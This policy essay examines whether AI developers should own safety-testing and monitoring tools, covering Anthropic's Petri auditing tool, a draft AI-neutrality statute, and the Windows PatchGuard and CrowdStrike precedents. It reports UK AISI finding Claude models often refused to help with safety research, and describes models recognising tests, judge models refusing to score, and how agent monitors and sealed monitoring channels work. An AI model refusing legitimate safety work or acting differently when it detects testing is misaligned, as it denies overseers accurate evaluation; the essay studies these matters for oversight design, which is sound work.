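The accounting firm Andersen had already built a second consulting practice by the time its original consulting arm, now Accenture, broke away in 2000. EY, KPMG and PwC also sold or spun off consulting businesses around that time and later built new ones. To keep model sales and testing tools under separate ownership, a law that made OpenAI sell Promptfoo would also have to stop OpenAI from launching another testing product.

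### Walls inside British audit firms

In July 2020, Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to turn their audit practices into separate units within each firm by June 2024. Each practice would have its own profit and loss account and a board with a majority of independent members. Over time, audit partners should not take out more profit than auditing earns, so that consulting profits would not subsidise them. The firms should base audit partners' pay above all on the quality of their audits.

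In the regulator's inspections of the largest audit firms, the share of audits that needed no more than limited improvements rose from about two-thirds in 2019/20 to about three-quarters in 2022/23. This is weak evidence for separation, because the figures include firms outside the Big Four and the improvement began before the separation was complete. Fines and closer scrutiny after failures such as the collapse of the construction company Carillion may also have contributed.

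Separating testing from the rest of the business would be harder to maintain at an AI developer than at an audit firm. A British audit partner might go easy on a client to help colleagues sell it consulting, but the partner's firm does not own the client. Promptfoo's testers would be examining the main product of their owner, OpenAI, which would still decide whether to expand or close the unit even if it never saw individual results. India's rating agencies had put their consulting in separate subsidiaries, but their consulting clients still got higher ratings.

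Pay and job moves would matter as much as the formal structure. OpenAI could reward staff in a separate safety-tools unit for finding faults that outsiders later confirm, and link none of their bonuses to model sales. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Without one, a tester might hesitate to criticise a team that could offer them their next job.

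### Banning the sale or banning the conduct

Regulators of online marketplaces face a similar choice. They could ban a platform from selling its own products, or let it sell them but stop it from favouring them. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) found that banning the platform's products can leave consumers worse off, even if the platform would otherwise copy outside sellers' products and steer buyers towards its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, rules against copying and steering work better than a ban.

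This result comes largely from price competition. The platform's product limits what outside sellers can charge, and a ban removes that limit.

Suppose a specialist's monitor is worth $100 a month to a customer, a developer's monitor is worth $80, and each costs $20 to supply. A basic alternative would leave the customer $30 better off. If the developer competes fairly, it can cut its price to $20 and leave the customer $60 better off. The specialist has to match that by charging $40.

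If the law bans the developer's monitor, the specialist has to compete only with the basic alternative. It can then charge $70, and the customer gains only $30.

Now suppose the developer may sell its monitor and hides the specialist's from two-thirds of customers. Those customers pay $50 for the developer's monitor and gain $30. The other third find the specialist, negotiate a price of $40 and gain $60. The average gain is $40, so in this example the ban is worse for customers than favouritism. A rule against favouritism is best for customers because they all gain $60. The specialist would prefer the ban because it would make a profit of $50 per customer instead of $20.

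The ranking can change. If hardly anyone found the specialist, favouritism would be no better for customers than the ban. Favouritism would be worse in the long run if it drove the specialist out of business before the specialist could develop a better monitor.

Anderson and Bedre Defolie (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Hybrid platform model*. In their model, a platform with its own products charges outside sellers higher fees than a pure marketplace would, which steers consumers towards the platform's products and leaves them worse off. This mechanism may be weaker in AI because toolmakers usually pay the same advertised price per token as other customers. A developer that raised this price to hurt toolmakers would also lose model sales, though it could avoid this by charging toolmakers a different price.

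Competition between platforms complicates the choice further. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) found that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to displace outside sellers. A developer might similarly include a guardrail to win customers from a rival. *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing* (Etro, 2023), a review of research on such marketplaces, found the trade-offs too complex for an easy conclusion about Amazon.

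These economic models cover products that compete with one another. An AI test can also reduce sales of its owner's main product by finding a fault in it, so the case for conduct rules instead of a ban is weaker for testing tools than for guardrails.

### How Petri works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test models for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Petri uses three AI models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The user starts with a short instruction called a seed. One built-in seed tests whether the target encourages a user who is having a manic episode.

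The auditor invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and talks with the target for up to 30 turns by default. It can simulate tools for the target to use. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. The judge then reads the conversation, scores it from 1 to 10 on measures such as flattery, and cites the messages that support each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a guide to the current version, Petri has more than 170 seeds and 38 measures, and users can replace any of them.

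In the first published results, from 111 scenarios, Anthropic found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional and noted that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 3 had one of the worst scores on at least one measure.

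Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) describes a more thorough comparison. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran 181 seed instructions on every target model. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then each scored all 362 conversations per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best.

Anthropic's tool placed an Anthropic model first or joint first both times. A biased tool would produce these results, but so would an accurate one if Anthropic's models were among the safest. The mixed panel makes judge bias a less likely explanation for the January result, although Anthropic still controlled the seeds.

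Anthropic also made Petri harder for its own models to recognise as a test by rewriting seed instructions and adding a filter for unrealistic messages. Together, the changes produced a median 47.3% drop in signs that Claude models recognised the test.

### The transfer to Meridian Labs

In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri, an AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as "neutral and credible". It compared the transfer to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

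Meridian's founder, J.J. Allaire, previously led the development of Inspect at the British government's AI Security Institute (Allaire, 2024, *Case Study*). Petri now runs on Inspect, which is an evaluation program. The institute's red team also works with Meridian on Petri, so a government evaluator now helps develop a tool that Anthropic formerly controlled.

Petri was open source before the transfer, so outsiders could already run and modify it. UK AISI had based its own tests of two Claude models on Petri. It reported that both often refused to help with safety research. The transfer changed who controls the official version, including its default tests.

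Petri's independence now depends partly on Meridian's funding. Meridian's guide to Petri names neither funders nor board members. The research group Epoch AI publishes a list of its paid work, including projects for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A similar list from Meridian would show whether any developer contributes to Petri's upkeep. The agreement transferring Petri from Anthropic to Meridian would show whether Anthropic kept a right to approve changes or take the tool back.

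The default tests also matter because many users will not write their own. Anthropic's set had 181 seeds in January, so much of the current set probably dates from when Anthropic was in charge. Meridian could publish who proposed each new seed and why it removed old ones.

The choice of judge now looks less balanced than it did under Anthropic. The sample commands in Meridian's guide use Claude models as both auditor and judge, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the target. Users can choose other models, but someone who copied the commands and changed only the target could test Claude with two other Claude models. An independent owner could reduce this risk by making a panel of judge models from several companies the default.

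A judge can also refuse to score a disturbing conversation. Meridian Labs changed Petri to keep such conversations but leave them unscored. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 conversations and the judge refuses to score five of those 10, the failure rate among scored conversations would be 5.3% instead of 10%. Anyone who publishes Petri results should therefore also report the number of refusals.

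After the transfer, Anthropic can still test its own models with Petri and choose the seeds, the judge and the results to publish. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Outside users still need a developer's permission to use its models, and Meridian warns that developers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

### What separation would cost

Separate ownership could rule out detectors that read a model's internal signals, called activations, which need much less compute than detectors that read its text. Anthropic, which uses such detectors, would have to stop using them, treat them as part of the model, or give an outside firm access to the activations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine sensitive material on site, with only some of the team seeing it under a strict confidentiality agreement. That could work for an occasional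 audit, but a guardrail has to check every request as it arrives.

A developer that could not sell safety tools would have less reason to build them. Suppose a tool would cost $10 million to develop, prevent $6 million of losses on the developer's own models and earn $8 million from customers. The developer would build the tool only if it could sell it. Developers sometimes build tools they don't expect to sell, such as Petri, but giving away a research tool is cheaper than supporting a commercial product.

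Founders and investors might also be less willing to start or fund specialist toolmakers if frontier developers could not buy them. The effect is probably modest, because security, networking and database companies have bought most of the specialist toolmakers sold so far.

The hardest problem may be defining a safety tool. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, attach a probe to it, run a separate detector on its answers, or sell a guardrail that customers install themselves. Any of the four can stop the same message. If a law separating the two businesses covered only the guardrail, developers could move their filtering into the model, where customers could not replace it. But extending the law to all four would forbid developers to build safeguards into their own models.

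General-purpose models make it even harder to separate models from safety tools, because a model becomes a safety tool whenever a customer asks it to check something. If a ban covered this use, Anthropic could not sell Claude to people who wanted to use it as the judge in Petri.

A regulator could define a safety tool as something a customer can buy, switch off or replace without changing models. This would cover Model Armor but not a model's trained refusals. But a developer could escape the definition by preventing customers from switching the tool off, which would make them worse off.

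The ban on self-evidence largely avoids these drawbacks. Anthropic could keep its probes and OpenAI could keep selling Promptfoo. The regulator would only need to check who produced a result and whose model it concerned.

However, the ban would have to cover the model that grades the test as well as the company that runs it. If an independent firm used Claude to grade Claude, the grading might still be lenient. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn of a similar circularity when researchers use AI models as simulated experts to estimate the risks of systems built in the same way. They would keep such estimates but add human oversight and checks against other evidence. A regulator could likewise accept Claude as one judge on a panel whose verdicts people had checked.

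### Which rule addresses which worry

Separate ownership mainly addresses the exclusion of outside safety tools. A developer with no tools of its own to sell would not gain tool sales or more loyal model customers by making an outside guardrail work less well. It could still gain by shutting out testers who might expose a fault in its model, so separate ownership would weaken the motive to exclude guardrails more than the motive to exclude tests.

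Separation would end OpenAI's financial interest in how Promptfoo compares GPT with Claude. But it would not change the tests OpenAI runs on its own models before release, which are the main reason for concern about lenient grading.

Moving safety tools into a separate unit within the company would reduce the conflict of interest slightly. Separate accounts would show if the developer was selling a guardrail below cost, and separate management would make it harder for the sales team to influence a test. But the developer would still receive the unit's profits and would still gain if rival tools failed.

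Barring developers from citing their own tools' results as proof of safety would address lenient grading, but only where someone demands proof. A shop that buys a model without asking for it would get no protection. Such demands are becoming more common, though. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

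The ban would also change the developer's reasons for excluding outsiders. A developer that needed an outside result could not shut out every tester, but it could give a lenient tester better access than others. The regulator would therefore have to assign the tester, or at least stop the developer from choosing it, and make sure the tester had enough access to do the work.

When a developer voluntarily gives away a safety tool, it can reassure people that the tool's tests do not favour the developer, and independent firms get a free tool to build on. Neither benefit requires a law, but the developer decides which tools to give away, and it is least likely to give away those that make its own models look bad.

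## Requiring equal access for independent safety tools

A law could let developers keep selling safety tools but require them to give independent tools the same access as their own. Such an interoperability mandate would directly address the exclusion of competitors. The closest precedent is a long dispute over security software for Windows. Microsoft's rivals nominally had equal access but still lacked features they wanted, and one of them later caused a worldwide outage.

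### What developers would have to share

Independent testers need the same version of the model that customers use, on the day customers get it, with the same price and request limits as the developer's own testing business. Developers could offer this now through their APIs. This access would reveal little that ordinary customers can't already see, though someone posing as a tester could use it to look for ways to attack the model.

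The duty would also have to stop a developer from closing a tester's account merely for sending harmful prompts. In July 2023, several leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, Stanford HAI judged that they had kept this promise unevenly.

A monitor needs a log of each step an agent takes, including the time, the tool it used, what it sent, what it received and whether a guardrail intervened. OpenAI's agent software can already send such logs to outside monitors. A common format would make them cheaper to use. If four developers each had their own format, ten monitoring firms would have to build a total of 40 connections. With one format, each of the 14 companies would need to build only one. The logs mainly expose the customer's data, such as addresses and orders.

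Reasoning traces are more sensitive because a competitor could train its own model on them. Developers could still supply them, as they have already done for a few outside evaluators.

A monitor that receives an agent's log afterwards can report that the agent wrongly cancelled an order, but can't prevent the cancellation. It can only do that if the agent pauses before acting and waits for the monitor's response. In 2026 Microsoft released a preview of this feature in Defender, its security software. Defender inspects the prompts, tool calls and tool responses of some AI agents on Windows computers, and can block risky actions. Microsoft also builds models, so Defender isn't independent, but an outside monitor could use the same kind of pause.

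A blocking point exposes the customer to the monitor's delays and failures. If an agent takes 40 actions and each check lasts half a second, the task takes 20 seconds longer. If the monitor stops working, the agent must either stop too or continue unchecked. The customer should be able to choose which happens for each type of action. An online shop might let its agent keep answering questions about delivery times but hold all refunds.

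Toolmakers also need advance notice of changes, because a new model or a renamed log field can break a monitor. Microsoft promised European regulators that it would document certain Windows interfaces as soon as outsiders received the first stable test version. An AI developer could similarly notify toolmakers when the first outside customer gets a preview. The notice would reveal launch plans, but confidentiality terms could protect them. However, a developer that didn't preview a new model to anyone outside the company would not have to give notice before launch. A minimum notice period, such as 30 days, would prevent this, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

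Finally, a parity rule would require the developer to give outside tools whatever access its own tool has. This would cover kinds of access that legislators had not thought to list, such as scores from a probe that reads the model's internal signals. A regulator could enforce the rule by requiring the developer's own tool to connect through the same documented interface as outside tools. The drawback is that the rule would not entitle rivals to any access beyond what the developer's tool uses.

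### The Vanderbilt draft law

Ramzanali and Rajan include a draft statute in their proposal for AI neutrality. It would bar model providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated customers" in price, access, speed, request limits, reliability or available model versions. They based this wording on American telecommunications law from 1934. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not themselves discriminate unfairly.

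The draft covers providers of any size that offer a foundation model across state or national borders, and anyone who owns or controls them. It defines a foundation model so broadly that almost any machine-learning system that turns inputs into outputs could qualify. A ten-person firm that rented out a small guardrail model might therefore owe the same duties as OpenAI. A threshold based on revenue or computing power would avoid this.

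Some practices would be illegal without any need to compare how customers are treated. A provider could not give its affiliates priority when computing power is scarce, or charge customers for switching models or using several at once. It also could not bundle a model with a product the model does not need. Read literally, this last rule might stop Google from including Model Armor in its Gemini Enterprise subscription, even though some businesses would otherwise have no guardrail. Legislators could exempt safety tools that customers are free to replace.

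The draft would also stop a provider from using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. A developer therefore could not copy a testing firm's questions into its own testing product. It is less clear whether the developer could train its model to do well on those questions, since that would not compete with the firm's product.

Providers would not have to serve companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on certain government lists, and they would not have to obstruct compliance with other laws. The security exception contains a drafting error. It states that the law does not require providers to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but it is presumably meant to let them do so. Even a corrected version would need limits like those in the EU's Digital Markets Act, because a developer could call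 almost any refusal a security measure.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rules. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a new digital regulator, and would consider letting state attorneys general and private companies sue. A toolmaker with five days' notice of losing access would need an emergency order more than damages several years later. The draft requires providers to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and quality, but not the speed or error rates that different customers get. Without that data, a toolmaker would struggle to prove that its service was worse than other customers'.

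### A monitor that asks for reasoning traces

Suppose an independent firm monitors the online shop's agent. The model's developer gives the firm summaries of the agent's reasoning, and the firm asks for the raw text.

If the developer withholds raw reasoning from everyone, including its own monitor, the request would probably fail, because the draft requires equal treatment but sets no minimum level of access. The draft also does not mention reasoning traces or logs.

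The firm has a better case if the developer's own monitor reads the raw text, but it has to show that this monitor is a "customer". The draft includes customers that the provider owns or operates, which would fit a subsidiary that sells monitoring. It fits less well for a monitor that the developer's own engineers built into its platform. Ramzanali and Rajan say elsewhere that neutrality should cover a provider's own uses, but their draft does not make this clear. A developer might therefore escape the rule by moving its monitoring team from a subsidiary into the main company. A sentence treating the provider's own products as customers would close this gap.

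The developer could also argue that the two monitors are not similarly situated, because its own monitor keeps the text inside its systems while the outside firm would take it elsewhere. That argument would be weaker if the firm agreed to run its software inside a secure system. The firm could point to outside evaluators who had read raw reasoning, but the developer would reply that a short, supervised assessment differs from a permanent commercial service.

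Winning might not help the firm much, since the developer could comply by taking the raw text away from its own monitor. In the earlier example, monitors caught 90% of harmful actions with full reasoning and 80% with summaries. If every monitor received only summaries, each would catch 80%, so the firm would have equal access but the shop would be less safe. To prevent this, a law would have to guarantee approved monitors a minimum level of access, regardless of what the developer's own tool used.

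### The dispute over the Windows kernel

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls a computer's other software. Some security companies altered the Windows kernel so that their products could intercept malicious programs. Virus writers altered it too, to hide their malware. Microsoft responded with Kernel Patch Protection, or PatchGuard, which shuts the computer down if it detects an unauthorised change to the kernel. PatchGuard was already in some 64-bit versions of Windows, but the new Windows Vista would bring it to many more users.

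In *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* (August 2006), Microsoft engineer Field defended the company's ban on altering the kernel. He wrote that Microsoft's own security products had to follow the same rule and that rivals could use several documented interfaces instead. Microsoft had considered exempting trusted companies, but it had no reliable way to tell their software from malicious software.

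Competitors were not satisfied. Symantec lobbied the EU, and McAfee accused Microsoft in a full-page Financial Times advertisement of shutting security companies out of vital parts of Vista, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006). PatchGuard's restrictions applied to everyone, but analysts cited by IT World Canada pointed out that they did not affect Microsoft's security products, which lacked some of the functions that rivals offered, such as intrusion prevention. An AI developer with a simple monitor could likewise withhold reasoning traces from every monitor with little effect on its own.

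On 13 October 2006, after talks with the European Commission, Microsoft announced a compromise under which it would keep PatchGuard but give security companies new interfaces to the kernel. Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006) also describes a solution to a dispute over security alerts. If a rival's product signalled to Windows that it would send a particular alert, Windows would stop sending its own. Windows would resume if the user removed that product, so the user would always have a source of warnings. AI developers could use a similar arrangement when a customer replaces a built-in guardrail with an outside one.

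Microsoft expected to release Vista to the public in January 2007. CRN's *Microsoft Releases Vista Kernel APIs To Rival Security Firms* reports that rival security firms first received a draft of the promised kernel interfaces. Microsoft planned to deliver the finished versions in an update later in 2007, according to Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard*. A mandate for AI tools would therefore need deadlines, because otherwise a new model could be out of date before outside monitors could read its logs.

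### What Microsoft promised in 2009

Microsoft made a broader commitment three years later, while settling a European case about its web browser and other products. That October, Microsoft said it had added a clause on security software after complaints from security companies (Microsoft, 2009). The browser promise was to become legally binding through a Commission decision, while the interoperability promise, which included the security clause, was a public undertaking.

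In the final text of its undertaking, dated 16 December, Microsoft (2009) promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and make them available to competing products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft would license it royalty-free to security companies on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could end the undertaking after ten years at the earliest, with a year's notice.

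The undertaking contained several useful ideas for AI. Microsoft had to let outsiders use its tools for testing whether products worked together, set up an internal compliance programme, and let other companies enforce their agreements in court or by arbitration. It also had to guarantee that some of its technical information was complete and accurate, but that guarantee covered matters such as file formats and communication protocols and did not clearly extend to the security interfaces.

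### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that, because of the 2009 undertaking, the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system" as Apple does (*Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown*). The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security within competition law and had never raised security concerns with the Commission (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). In September the EU's top competition enforcer said again that competition law had not made the outage worse (Crofts and Hirst, 2024).

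The text of the undertaking only partly supports Microsoft's claim. Microsoft had to offer rivals any kernel interface that its own security products used, but the security clause did not require it to keep the kernel open. As worded, the clause allowed Microsoft to move its own products out of the kernel and give everyone the same interfaces elsewhere. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking as early as December 2019, though the spokesman's remark implies that it had not.

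Internet Governance Project (2024) argues more generally that regulators who require openness trade some security for easier market entry. Its article conflates the 2006 changes to Vista with the 2009 undertaking, but the trade-off is real. Access helped create a competitive market for security software, where CrowdStrike had a share of about 20%, but it also meant that one supplier's error could crash its customers' computers.

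Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* traces the crash to CrowdStrike's kernel software, which tried to read an invalid part of memory. A failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an ordinary program can fail and restart on its own. Microsoft acknowledged that its own security products also ran partly in the kernel, where they can start early, resist tampering and sometimes work faster. It advised security companies to keep only a small part of their software there.

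CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by releasing the update in stages. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would start a private preview the next month of a way for security products to run outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) adds that the companies in its security programme must now release updates gradually, watch for problems and test how they would respond to an incident. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards. ESET, another security company, said it was giving Microsoft detailed feedback to help ensure that the change did not weaken protection or slow products down.

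Microsoft said that participation had to be "equal and transparent", according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. But it still sets conditions for its competitors, and it did not say in its June announcement whether its own product, Defender, will leave the kernel on the same terms.

A faulty AI monitor that only reads logs may miss something or raise false alarms, but one that can block actions could halt thousands of businesses' agents at once. A mandate could therefore give blocking access only to toolmakers that release updates gradually and have a tested way to switch their monitor off. The same conditions should apply to the developer's own monitor.

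### Copying, secrecy and privacy

The strongest argument against sharing raw reasoning is the risk of copying. A monitor that checked 100,000 actions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, would receive 200 million tokens daily. The reasoning might also reveal trade secrets, or help attackers learn how a model decides whether to refuse a request.

A contract could forbid the toolmaker from training on the text, keeping it for long or sharing it. Such a contract costs little and would deter an established firm with a reputation to lose. But the developer might never discover a breach, and a small firm might be unable to pay for the damage.

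A secure environment gives stronger protection. The toolmaker's software would run inside a sealed system that receives the reasoning and releases only a verdict. If the monitor could return only "allow" or "block" and one of 16 reasons for each action, it would release at most five bits per action, or about 63 kilobytes a day for 100,000 actions. A dishonest toolmaker that used the whole channel to smuggle out text would get about 10,000 words a day, or several times that with compression, out of roughly 150 million words of reasoning.

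This protection would make the monitor harder to improve, because its makers could not read the cases it got wrong. The shop would also get a less useful explanation of each alert. The developer could let a few approved engineers examine a small sample on site, under a confidentiality agreement.

The toolmaker has its own secrets, so it may not want to run its detector on a competitor's computers. A neutral company could host the system instead, but the obvious candidates, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have all invested in frontier developers. An independent body would have to supervise the host unless the host had no way to inspect the detector.

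Vetting would limit who gets access. Microsoft's objection in 2006, that it could not distinguish good software from bad, is less relevant here because the developer would deal with an identified company under contract. A developer's interest in rejecting its competitors is the greater problem. An outside body could vet toolmakers instead, with published security standards and a deadline for each decision.

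Whoever vets the tools would also have to decide whether one developer's tool can receive another developer's reasoning. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, for example, so Anthropic would have good reason not to send it Claude's raw reasoning. The Vanderbilt draft has no general exception for competing model developers. Giving the right of access only to independent tools would avoid the problem, but customers who prefer a rival developer's monitor would have less choice.

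Privacy is easier to protect if the customer controls the access. The shop could authorise a monitor for its own agent, and the developer would then send only that agent's records. The software could replace names and addresses with codes when the monitor does not need them, but a monitor may need the real address to detect that an agent has leaked it.

Every new connection gives attackers another possible way in. Before adding an interface to the kernel, Microsoft asked whether an existing one or a simpler design would do. AI developers could similarly maintain one well-tested connection for all monitors.

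### Why access does less about lenient grading

Equal access removes several ways a developer could make a rival tool worse. It does not change how the developer tests its own models, and those tests could still be too lenient even if every independent monitor had full reasoning traces.

Giving outside firms better access can discourage leniency by making them more likely to expose the developer. In the earlier example, five outside firms, each with a 3% chance of exposing the developer, were enough to make leniency unprofitable. If better access raised each firm's chance to 5%, three firms would be enough.

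This works only if the firms look for the problem and are free to publish what they find. A monitor hired by a shop looks for mistakes by the shop's agent, and the shop may want the results kept private. The findings would also come too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model.

Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators need access and also control over what they test, how they test it, what they publish and whether they can continue. They describe a 2025 international test of AI agents, for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. The Kenyan researchers contributed much of the content, but this does not show that they could have repeated the evaluation on their own.

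A law meant to prevent lenient grading would therefore have to give an evaluator access to a model before its release, enough time and computing power to repeat the developer's tests, and a right to publish the results. An interoperability mandate could require the technical connections for this work, but the developer should not choose the evaluator.
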